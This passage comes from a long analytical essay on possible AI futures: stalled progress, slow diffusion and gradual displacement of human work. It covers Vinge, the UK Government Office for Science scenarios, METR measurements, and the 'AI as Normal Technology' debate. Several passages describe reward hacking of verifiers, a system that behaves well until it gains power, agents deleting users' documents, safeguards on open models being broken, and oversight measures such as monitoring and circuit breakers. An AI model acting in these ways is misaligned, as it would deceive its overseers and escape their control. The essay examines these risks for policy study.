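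Continued growth leads to the singularity. The fourth scenario, "Ubiquitous Law Enforcement", follows none of the three curves. In it, computing lets a state enforce its laws everywhere. This would require only a few more years of better hardware, but also spectacular and "malignant" advances in software. Ordinary people could therefore fall permanently under someone else's control even without superhuman machines.

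### Vinge's three long-run paths

Vinge charted the centuries after the Age of Failed Dreams in diagrams without a time axis. They plot technology against population, both on logarithmic scales, with technology measured by the most powerful single energy source people can build. The human record starts with fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts, passes a billion people and one megawatt in the age of steam, and reaches power plants of 13 gigawatts, about 43 million times the starting value. The Black Death is barely visible at this scale. Humanity looks steady, though Vinge added that we may not have seen the whole story yet.

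In Vinge's scenario "A Return to MADness", environmental stress drives countries back into mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers deter each other because an attack would destroy both sides. One "bad afternoon" the missiles are launched and the population collapses. In the summary of the talk, the survivors return to the Stone Age and slowly die out. Vinge thought that fear of nuclear terrorism had made people forget how narrowly the world avoided disaster between 1970 and 1990, when tens of thousands of warheads might have gone off within days, perhaps without any deliberate political decision. He was sceptical of well-known claims about nuclear winter, though. His main objection to deterrence was that very clever people are employed to keep raising the level of damage that planners consider acceptable.

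"The Golden Age" is the optimistic counterpart. Population falls peacefully to about three billion, everyone reaches a high standard of living, and both power and population grow again in the very long run. Vinge was hopeful because he thought people can change within a generation and, given information, communication and some hope, quickly start to behave more wisely than their elites. He thought the internet was already helping, and suggested his novel *Rainbows End* as an illustration. He acknowledged a precedent, *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) by the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, which presented the end of progress as a golden age. In Vinge's version, people would still have thousands of years of work catching up on all the insights that, by Edelson's rule, they had missed.

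Vinge's policy proposal for this path, and for most of the others, was research into longer healthy life. People who expect to be alive in 500 years have a personal reason to care about what happens then, and eventually some people would remember the distant past. Vinge rejected the objection that large numbers of old people would deaden society, because it assumes they would be frail, and nobody has ever met someone who is very old but has a young body. He compared the possible benefit to what early human tribes gained from members aged 35 to 65. The analogy is attractive but proves little, because the tribal elders eventually died and others took over their positions. Rulers who live for centuries might plan further ahead, or they might never give up power. The proposal would also take generations to work, so it would do little to prevent a war in the next few decades.

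In Vinge's scenario "The Wheel of Time", disaster and recovery alternate. Even with the best planning, natural disasters or destructive technology eventually cause civilisation to collapse or at least falter. Nobody knows how severe or how long these cycles would be, though Vinge thought the worst could probably kill everyone. The lasting heroes of this world are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers" who recover lost tools, as in his novel *A Deepness in the Sky*.

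In his slides, Vinge calls the Wheel of Time much more plausible than the Golden Age, but doesn't rank it against a nuclear end. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, he thought it the most probable of the three. Both assessments assume a stall, and he still expected a singularity. He was cautious because humanity has only one history to learn from. A society in the Golden Age could experiment gently with population size and lifespan over centuries, but it could never be sure that it was in the Golden Age, or that the next experiment wouldn't destroy it. He therefore ended the talk with a plea for self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth.

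### Two slowdowns with the same capability

Unlike Vinge's stalled world, the two slowdown scenarios of the British Government Office for Science contain a great deal of AI worth worrying about. In both, AI improvement slows after 2028 but does not stop. By 2030, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, and works as well as a competent human assistant on clearly defined tasks. It speeds up AI research without fully automating it. People remain better at strategy, negotiation, original ideas and any work with a vague goal.

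The scenarios differ in what causes the slowdown and in nearly everything around the technology:

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the slowdown | limits of computing power, of current model designs and of specialised data | conflict disrupts the supply of chips |
| Access to models (1 to 5) | 3 | 5 |
| Freedom given to AI systems | often limited | often considerable |
| International cooperation (1 to 5) | 3 | 2 |
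| Cyberattack and defence | defence generally keeps pace | attack generally outpaces defence |

In Slow Burn, companies hesitate to give AI much access or autonomy, because the systems are not reliable enough, liability is unclear and much of the public is hostile. Agents still surprise their operators, but typically by deleting emails or documents. AI also finds and repairs security flaws, and new software contains far fewer of them. Even so, hostile states use AI agents to argue with voters online before elections, fabricated images and recordings undermine trust in the news, and many young people depend on AI companions for friendship. Attacks by states are frequent but don't escalate, because defences hold.

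In Open Frontier, the conflict that slows AI down also makes it more dangerous. Chips become scarce, so businesses turn from the expensive leading systems to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. These models are cheap, need less computing power and soon perform almost as well as the best closed systems. However, users can remove their safeguards, and nobody can monitor how they are used. Businesses also give AI considerable freedom to act. The world divides into an American and a Chinese sphere, and Western rules have little influence on the makers of the leading Chinese models.

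One of these worlds is much safer than the other because they differ in who can obtain the models, how freely people let them act, whether states cooperate, and whether defenders can find and repair weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them. Funding for safety research does not explain the difference, because investors cut back and the research suffers in both scenarios. However, the office changes several variables at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them matters most. Open models also help defenders, since independent researchers can examine them thoroughly, and the office does not estimate how this benefit compares with the help they give attackers.

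A stall may itself push the world towards Open Frontier, because followers can catch up when the leading companies slow down. According to the evidence the office collected, an open model of equal capability already appears about three months after a closed one. If the leaders stopped improving altogether, the lag would soon stop mattering, and any protection that depended on keeping the best models closed would be lost. Slow Burn avoids the worst of this because the gap narrows less and organisations are more cautious, but it isn't obvious that either would hold in a real slowdown with falling prices.

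### The plateau of 2026

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a scenario in which progress stalls earlier. In this Plateau scenario, from *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) assumed that companies would use up the high-quality text on the internet, that larger models would then bring sharply diminishing returns, and that artificial training data would prove expensive and ineffective.

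To keep making progress, the companies train models by trial and error, using programs called verifiers to grade each attempt. This works for narrowly defined tasks. But each field needs its own verifier, and models often learn to exploit flaws in the verifier without mastering the task, a problem known as reward hacking. AI agents help write new verifiers, but these are even easier to exploit. A trade war and a weak economy end the funding for giant data centres, and by late 2026 progress has largely levelled off.

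One of the scenario's two endings, A Bright Winter, begins in 2027, when the leading company makes a last attempt by training a model with five times as much computing power as any public one. The gains are modest. AI shares crash, many start-ups fail, and only established companies come through safely. Useful AI still spreads, because engineers can now compress good models to run on phones and laptops. Doctors learn to check AI's advice, large companies strengthen their defences, and AI still can't design a new biological weapon. By 2029 people regard AI as one tool among many. This is the most reassuring stall in the recent literature, but its safety depends heavily on the assumption that AI stops short of being able to help with such a weapon.

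*The future of AI*, the online edition of the Centre for Future Generations' study, concludes that there is no "business-as-usual scenario", because even the AI of 2025 could change work and culture once it was widely used.

### Whether AI capability is slowing

METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI completes in half of its attempts, shows no sign of the plateau that should have been visible by now. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, about 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November, METR published new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on an article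 in The Information, that recent models complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length still doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Critics have raised several objections to this measure. Lee points out that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, too wide to show whether progress had sped up. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success in half of all attempts is a low standard for work that has to be reliable, and that the tasks come only from software development. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that a computer scores every task, that none involves dealing with other autonomous agents, that few penalize mistakes, and that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

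These objections are good reasons not to read "a week" as a week of somebody's actual job, but they are much weaker evidence for a stall. Even the lower end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is above the 3 hours estimated for GPT-5 half a year earlier, and a measure that exaggerates every model's abilities in the same way would still show when the models stopped improving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of tests and shows a less dramatic rise, but also no slowdown. Marcus notes that Claude Mythos, the model that alarmed many readers of METR's graph in May 2026, was not far off the index's existing trend. The blogger thezvi, who expects very fast progress, grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The case for an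 acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

METR examined Anthropic's AI progress between August and October 2026, with access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. It also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months.

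The finding about obstacles is the most relevant to a stall, but it is also the weakest. METR said it was not confident in this finding because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the review. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR also warned that its index favours tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

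The share of code that AI writes is another common indicator, but a poor test of whether progress is stalling. Anthropic said AI wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. That counts against Vinge's first symptom, that software remains the work of human engineers. But AI also writes nearly all code in Slow Burn, so the share could rise to 100 percent even if progress were already slowing.

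The best evidence for a coming stall is that models do poorly on tasks that require judgement. METR's November tests included tasks without a checkable answer. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Trial-and-error training is hard to apply to such work, because no computer can grade it.

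An earlier METR experiment, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, measured how much AI could add to a real research effort. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the time needed to train a small language model from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each further 1 percent reduction. It then gave each of six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cut the time by about 1 and 1.5 percent, while older models such as GPT-5 made no improvement that could be confirmed. Newer models may do better, but the result counts against the assumption that AI would quickly find a way around an obstacle that had stopped human researchers.

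Companies' internal data also show AI to be less capable than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon grew from June to October, but much more slowly than the extrapolations predict, so Naam's comparison is evidence that progress in messy work is slow, not that it has stopped.

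AI today therefore already has the uneven abilities described in Slow Burn. It is very strong at tasks where answers can be checked and weak at tasks where they can't. The time horizon could keep doubling for years while judgement hardly improved, which would look like a slowdown to most employers.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. Measurements up to November 2026 cannot refute this. But METR's twelve-month expectation covers most of 2027 and conflicts with Ord's, so the next year of measurements will support one over the other.

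### Which causes of a stall remain open

Vinge suggested that progress might stall because nobody learns to "do the software". Of the proposed causes, this one has lost the most plausibility. Software now improves partly because software writes it, and AI developers cannot easily buy as much hardware as their models can use. The Centre for Future Generations assumed a general inability to carry out long tasks, which has also become implausible for work that a computer can check.

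His second link, the loss of buyers, looks weak for now, since customers aren't turning away from AI the way they turn away from chips in Vinge's scenario. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he could observe.

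Investors could still do so, and they pay for much of the hardware in advance. According to the latest report of AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, AI "is not yet paying its way" (reported in Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio fears a real financial crash if progress stalls, because people are investing trillions on the assumption that it will continue at its current pace (quoted in Landymore, *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*). The order of events would differ from Vinge's. Demand could be growing quickly and still fall short of what investors had paid for, and the shortage of money would then slow the research. Both British slowdown scenarios include a market correction in 2028. The Government Office for Science expects any downturn to be milder than the crash of 2008, since large companies have paid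 for much of the investment out of their profits, but says it would not prevent severe risks from AI.

The office cites estimates that public text written by people may run out before 2030. In mathematics and programming, practice on automatically graded problems has so far replaced much of that text. For tasks that only experience or expert opinion can grade, a shortage of data may still stall progress.

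Current model designs could also reach their limits. The AI100 report finds that scaling, or making models and their training runs larger, is already reaching its limits. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, believes that advanced AI needs a different kind of model that learns from the physical world. Bengio considers such a limit clearly possible but calls a stall the "minority scenario". A steady trend is only weak evidence that no limit is near, because a method can work well until shortly before it stops working.

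In Open Frontier, progress stalls because a conflict cuts off the supply of chips. Performance curves can't rule this out, because chip production depends on a small number of suppliers and the probability of a war in East Asia doesn't depend on how well models perform. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic, but the company's computing power was still growing throughout, so the speed-up doesn't show that progress would survive a shortage.

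### When a stall ends

A stall delays an intelligence explosion but does not necessarily prevent one. In Slow Burn, the failure of current methods suggests that transformative AI requires fundamentally new model designs, and laboratories keep looking for them. The Government Office for Science therefore warns that institutions could be caught off guard when somebody succeeds, although they might also use the extra years to prepare.

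The other ending of the Plateau scenario, which Özcan and colleagues call Decentralised Mayhem, shows how the surprise could happen. The leading company's giant training run succeeds in 2027, producing an agent that works reliably for long periods. Policymakers, used to disappointment, treat it as an isolated success. Within four months a rival matches it and releases its own model openly, protected by a new technique meant to prevent retraining for harmful purposes. Researchers break the protection by December. Criminals then launch so many attacks on shops, logistics networks and local governments that even unsophisticated ones get through. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open release of large models only after copies have spread too widely to be recalled.

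This world remains survivable, since governments build new defences and daily life goes on with less trust. The two endings share the same history up to 2027, including widespread use of open models, which do little harm in A Bright Winter. Open release becomes dangerous in the other ending because capability rises suddenly while defences are still at the level they were during the plateau.

A late breakthrough would be harder to handle than an early one for several reasons. In Slow Burn, AI companies respond to the slowdown by investing in industrial capacity and selling existing models more widely. There could therefore be many more chips to run a new design and many more organisations ready to install it. If the design depended less on scale, as the office thinks it might, more companies and countries could copy it, and control over large data centres would offer less protection. China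 might also find it first, since the office expects a slowdown to help China catch up with the United States and possibly overtake it.

Whether institutions use the time well depends largely on what they keep funding while progress seems to have stalled. Safety research is among the first things to lose money in both British slowdown scenarios, which is a poor sign. Repairing old software, training people to respond to attacks and testing each new model would be useful even if the breakthrough never came, so they are easier to defend in a budget than preparations for a machine that few people still expect after years of failed predictions.

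## Futures in which capable AI spreads slowly

Even if AI progress does not stall, its effects may take decades to arrive. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable indefinitely, but argue that a capability changes little until somebody builds a reliable product on it and people reorganise their work around that product. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had enormous effects, but over decades. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects that a technology able to replace people in much of what they do deserves a stronger word. This is a fair objection to the label, but it does not weaken the argument about why AI's effects may arrive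 slowly.

### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the development of products, and both from diffusion. In a talk on the essay, Narayanan split diffusion into early adoption and later adaptation, and gave every stage its own measure and its own speed limits:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
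| Invention | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | an AI code editor | trials with working professionals | systems are capable but unreliable |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps with AI | surveys | people need time to learn |
| Adaptation | extreme personalisation | economic statistics | organisations, laws and norms have to change |

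Speeding up the first stage does little to speed up the others, because product developers have to learn from real-world use, which is slow and sometimes dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. That loop took more than two decades, because each round put people at risk and could be only somewhat larger than the last. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in every industry, and sometimes in every firm.

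The delay is longest where mistakes are most serious. Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues, listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One cautionary case is a tool for predicting sepsis that Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

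Their main historical example is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity statistics. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor kept the old layout and gained little. The large gains came once each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines along a production line in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new ways of controlling production, more independent workers, and different hiring and training. Firms in each industry had to work out these changes by experiment, because nobody could deduce them from the design of the motor.

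The example explains why a better motor would not have helped much in 1890. It gives less reason to expect that AI will also need decades, because a motor can't redesign the factory around it. According to Sarma and colleagues, people who expect rapid diffusion think that advanced AI could do this by adapting to each organisation, learning on the job and removing the obstacles to its own use, while firms that waited would lose out to competitors. Regulators and courts would still be slow, but much of the reorganisation that delayed electrification might go faster.

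### What the adoption data show

AI appears to have gained users quickly, but most figures on what they get out of it don't suggest rapid diffusion. In August 2024, within two years of generative AI's first mass-market release, 40 percent of American adults used it. Personal computers had reached 20 percent after three years, though they cost far more than a chatbot account. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that generative AI use covered only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

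The most common evidence that AI is spreading quickly is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss this figure as a count of curious early users, and note that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. This part of their argument has held up poorly. According to the Government Office for Science, weekly users rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025.

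Narayanan and Kapoor's better point is that people with access to a capability may not use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. Then OpenAI released GPT-5, which switched between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically. This gives both sides some support. A good product mattered more than raw capability, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but a single release removed the obstacle.

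*The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that AI use was concentrated in a small minority of American firms, mostly larger and knowledge-intensive businesses, with little use in construction and wholesale trade. The share of firms using AI, as measured by an unchanged Census Bureau question, has since risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. If that pace continued, half of all firms would be using AI in a little under five years.

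Large companies are adopting AI faster, but with limited results so far. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

Software is the most instructive case because AI is very good at programming, the work is already digital, and no regulator has to approve most programs. Even there, most of the gain doesn't reach customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Once code is quick to write, slower steps such as review, testing and deciding what to build limit how much gets released. A 30 percent rise in releases is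 still a large effect for a tool this new.

Economists use the term "productivity J-curve" for a pattern in which a new technology first brings costs and reorganisation, and only later raises output. The owner of a newly electrified factory in 1900 could not have told whether electricity was in the early part of such a curve or was just being integrated slowly. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the data on AI also fit both explanations.

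### Why people might stay in control

Slow diffusion gives institutions time, but it doesn't by itself make AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety, and they say readers can accept either argument without the other. They distinguish capability from power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that people decide what AI may do, however capable it becomes. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could keep such a system from acquiring power, so they put their hopes in alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Narayanan and Kapoor think limiting AI's power is easier.

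Most of the methods Narayanan and Kapoor propose for controlling AI are ordinary engineering. They reject human approval of every decision, because the person either approves everything without checking or loses out to a competitor who skips the step. Many options lie between that and full delegation. Auditors can test a system before and during use, and monitoring can call in a person when the system behaves unusually. Circuit breakers can halt it automatically, as they now halt stock trading. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, limits a system's access to what its task requires. Designers can also make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect specifying tasks for AI and supervising it to make up a growing share of human work.

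Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI could talk its way out of such controls. They predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They expect a dangerous system to fail long before it could do serious harm, because organisations test new systems on minor work first. For example, a robot that stole paperclips when sent to fetch them as fast as possible would never be put in charge of a factory. A system that behaved well only until it had enough power would pass such tests, but they consider this kind of deception an engineering problem and say AI can help detect it.

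The argument relies on companies having a reason to be careful. They did in self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most cautious of the large developers, became the leader, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and closed. They did not in social media, where harm from a recommendation algorithm is much harder to trace to its cause than a crash, so customers and regulators were slow to punish it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some uses of AI will resemble social media. They also leave military AI out of their analysis entirely, which is a serious gap in any argument that humanity would survive, since armed forces have strong reasons to accept risks that a taxi company would not.

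### When precautions make things worse

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing for AI disasters through resilience, which means limiting the damage from shocks that nobody can foresee in detail. It includes better cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, which includes export controls, licences for building powerful models and bans on open-weight ones. The knowledge needed to build AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so they think enforcing these restrictions would require ever harsher measures.

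"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm. The worst dangers in that world come from people who use AI to exploit, deceive or dominate others, and restrictions would concentrate AI in fewer hands. Thousands of applications would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses, much as the world's Windows machines did when computer worms spread through them in the 2000s. Fewer outside researchers could study the models, and society would be less prepared if one leaked. Some safety measures would also give AI more power, for instance by letting a central model read people's private data to judge their intentions.

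Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that policies suited to one kind of future could do harm in the other. Openly releasing models and encouraging competition would spread power if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence impossible to contain. They don't believe probability estimates can settle which policies to choose, because nobody has a sound basis for them, so they ask for policies that would remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions prove wrong. Most of their resilience measures pass this test, but openly releasing the most powerful models does not. Nobody can recall a model once others have copied it, whereas a government can repeal an unnecessary licensing requirement. Their best reply is that licensing could create an AI monopoly, which might also become permanent if its owners grew strong enough to block the repeal.

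The argument also covers less than its admirers sometimes assume. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that it applies to aggressive laws against hypothetical dangers, not to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or lost jobs.

### Slow but not normal

In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), the blogger oliviahelens largely grants that institutions will absorb AI slowly, but she attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI itself. She argues that a transformation can take decades and still be unlike any earlier one. Electricity gave people better tools to carry out their plans, while AI can increasingly do the planning, so the record of jobs reappearing after each wave of automation may be a poor guide to AI's effect on work.

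She also criticizes the claim that AI will not be more intelligent than people who work with AI. The claim is nearly true by definition, because every improvement in the machine also counts as an improvement in the team. After losing to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human with a computer would beat the best computer alone. By about 2013, she says, the human partner had become useless. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because fast calculation decides who wins. She answers that AI also far surpassed human experts at predicting protein structures, where speed was not what limited people.

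Recent evidence already challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions, which concern forecasting and persuasion. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public and, by extrapolation, would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. On persuasion, a 2025 study found that GPT-4 usually beat people in debates when given personal information about its opponents. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, since many people give willingly. They have not said how large a sacrifice would count.

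Her objection to the idea that AI must earn trust step by step is harder to answer. Armed forces already use AI, and some people let it reply to their messages without checking. If organisations skip steps when a rival is close behind, a slow average rate of adoption offers little protection, because one reckless user in a critical position may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The observation that would decide

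The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated AI research leads to superintelligence within a few years. In November 2025 the two camps published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Both sides hold that alignment is unsolved, that current AI must not control critical systems on its own, and that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous. The last point is a notable concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, who otherwise think the risks of AI come mainly from its deployment.

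The statement also rules out several popular tests of which camp is right. Both camps think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, so high scores would not refute the normal view. Neither would be very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029, so a failure of that kind would not count against the *AI 2027* view. Slow diffusion today doesn't settle the question either, because the *AI 2027* side also expects it until there is what the statement calls strong AGI, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, only faster and cheaper.

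According to the joint statement, the normal-technology view would have failed or lost its usefulness if strong AGI were developed and in use within about ten years. Three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for the development of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Planners can't wait until 2035 for an answer, but the reason for the disagreement suggests an earlier sign. *Lab vs. Life* explains that superintelligence in *AI 2027* develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, whereas in the normal view progress comes from constant exchange between research and real-world use. Planners can therefore watch whether a model fresh from the laboratory can take over an unfamiliar job, in a firm that has not reorganised, and do it reliably within weeks. The external speed limits are failing if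 it can, and holding if every occupation needs its own years of trial and error, as driving did. Automated AI research would not be conclusive on its own, though Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

### Augmented Growth and what keeps it safe

Of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth is the closest to a controllable future of this kind, although AI spreads faster in it than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. By 2030 AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Most firms use it to produce more with roughly the same staff, and unemployment stays stable. People direct teams of AI agents, review their output and deal with customers and colleagues. Real wages grow at a rate last seen in the 2000s. The economy could grow by as much as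 a third over the 2030s, or about 3 percent a year, which is fast by recent British standards but far from explosive.

The safety of this scenario depends on some favourable assumptions. Dangerous incidents happen early enough to prompt developers and governments to act, and are mild enough that action is still possible. The incidents are also visible and clearly caused by AI, unlike the harms of social media. The European Union, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and other allies then agree on safety standards for the most capable systems. Finally, power grids and data centres can't keep up with demand, so organisations ration AI and keep people in many roles they might otherwise have automated.

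The shortage of computing power protects people only until somebody builds enough power stations and data centres, and every firm in this economy has a reason to pay for them. Human review is also fragile if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that constant approval becomes a formality. In the Transformation Economy scenario, equally capable AI has already replaced people in most cognitive tasks.

The Government Office for Science suggests that its good outcome may not last. In that scenario, many workers have already lost skills and struggle whenever the AI systems fail. The office warns that in the 2030s the legal, social and physical reasons for keeping people involved may stop applying to more and more occupations. It also warns that dangerous systems could spread, because compliance with the standards is partial and hard to verify, and suspicion is growing that some countries are evading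 them.

### Many services instead of one agent

People could keep control of AI more easily if nobody needed to build a powerful, independent agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed an alternative called Comprehensive AI Services. In this design, society gets broad machine intelligence from many services, each of which performs a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation service can be better than any human translator without having any goal beyond translating the text it is given. For a larger project, such as a bridge, some services could propose designs and others could look for faults or estimate costs, and people would choose among the results.

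Services can develop new services, so the collection can grow to cover anything people want done. Drexler accepted that this could automate AI research and make it much faster, so his design doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. But it allows rapid improvement without the single self-improving agent that most stories of machine takeover require, and it would make a slower future safer too.

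Competition would preserve such an arrangement where tasks are short, results are easy to check and the operator pays for mistakes. A narrow service is easier to test and insure, and a firm can replace it without rebuilding everything else. But each boundary between services adds delay, because somebody has to inspect the last result and specify the next task. Narayanan and Kapoor envision people working at these boundaries, but they call the wish to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end an "ever-present temptation". They expect the resulting errors to discourage it. Errors become a weaker deterrent as AI grows more reliable, because they are rarer and a customer may never see one before signing the contract.

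The industry has so far moved only partly in Drexler's direction. Companies sell AI as a service and limit what many of their products can access. But thousands of applications often run on one general model, so services that look separate can share the same flaw. The fastest-growing products are also agents that work for hours towards a goal. Bounded services would probably survive in medicine or aviation, where regulators can insist on them. In trading, cyber operations and war, where the faster side wins, they would last only if rivals could agree on limits and check that others kept to them.

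## Futures in which AI gradually replaces people in work and decisions

In these futures, AI keeps improving without an intelligence explosion and mostly does what its operators want, but it takes over so many jobs and decisions that people may lose the ability to change course. Where rivals can't agree on limits, firms will probably hand AI larger and larger pieces of work, each for sound commercial reasons.

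### Transformation Economy

In its Transformation Economy scenario, the Government Office for Science assumes that AI is as capable as in the Augmented Growth scenario, but that firms have fewer reasons to keep people in their jobs. Running AI costs far less than paying a person for the same work, so from 2029 most firms automate many of their remote roles, and large companies can operate with hardly any staff.

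Two American companies supply the leading systems because nobody else can afford the largest training runs. Some of their competitors have already collapsed, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind. Much of the profit from automating British banks and professional firms goes abroad, while the British government collects less income tax and pays out more in welfare. Unemployed people spend less, which cancels out almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought. AI becomes the decisive political issue, with large protests and populist parties campaigning against it.

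The fall in spending is painful, but it gives business owners a reason to care whether the public has money. That reason is much weaker in Take-Off, the British scenario with an intelligence explosion, because luxury spending by asset owners and an investment boom keep the economy growing quickly while millions of people are out of work.

In Transformation Economy, the office expects displaced workers to find lower-paid jobs in care, hospitality and construction. Robots may later take those jobs too, since the office thinks large-scale automation of physical work is increasingly likely by 2040. It suggests that society might then need a new social contract, because the present one gives people resources in exchange for their labour.

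People could still reverse course in 2030, but some countries would find it much easier than others. The United States could regulate or nationalise the two companies. Britain depends on systems it doesn't own, and the office warns that Washington might restrict access to them.

### Obedient machines and a robot economy

Two narratives that appeared online in 2025 take such changes much further. The first runs to 2040 and assumes that engineers learn in time to control the goals of AI systems. By 2028, AI is superhuman at programming, mathematics and much of AI research. An explosion doesn't follow, because research still requires expensive experiments and AI is no better than people at long projects without a clear measure of success. The author later explained that AI keeps getting more intelligent after 2028, but that hardly anyone notices because other things hold the economy back.

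This is the weakest part of the story. One critic objected that progress seems to slow around 2030 without explanation. He expected superhuman engineers to build a robot economy that reproduces as fast as grass within only a year or two.

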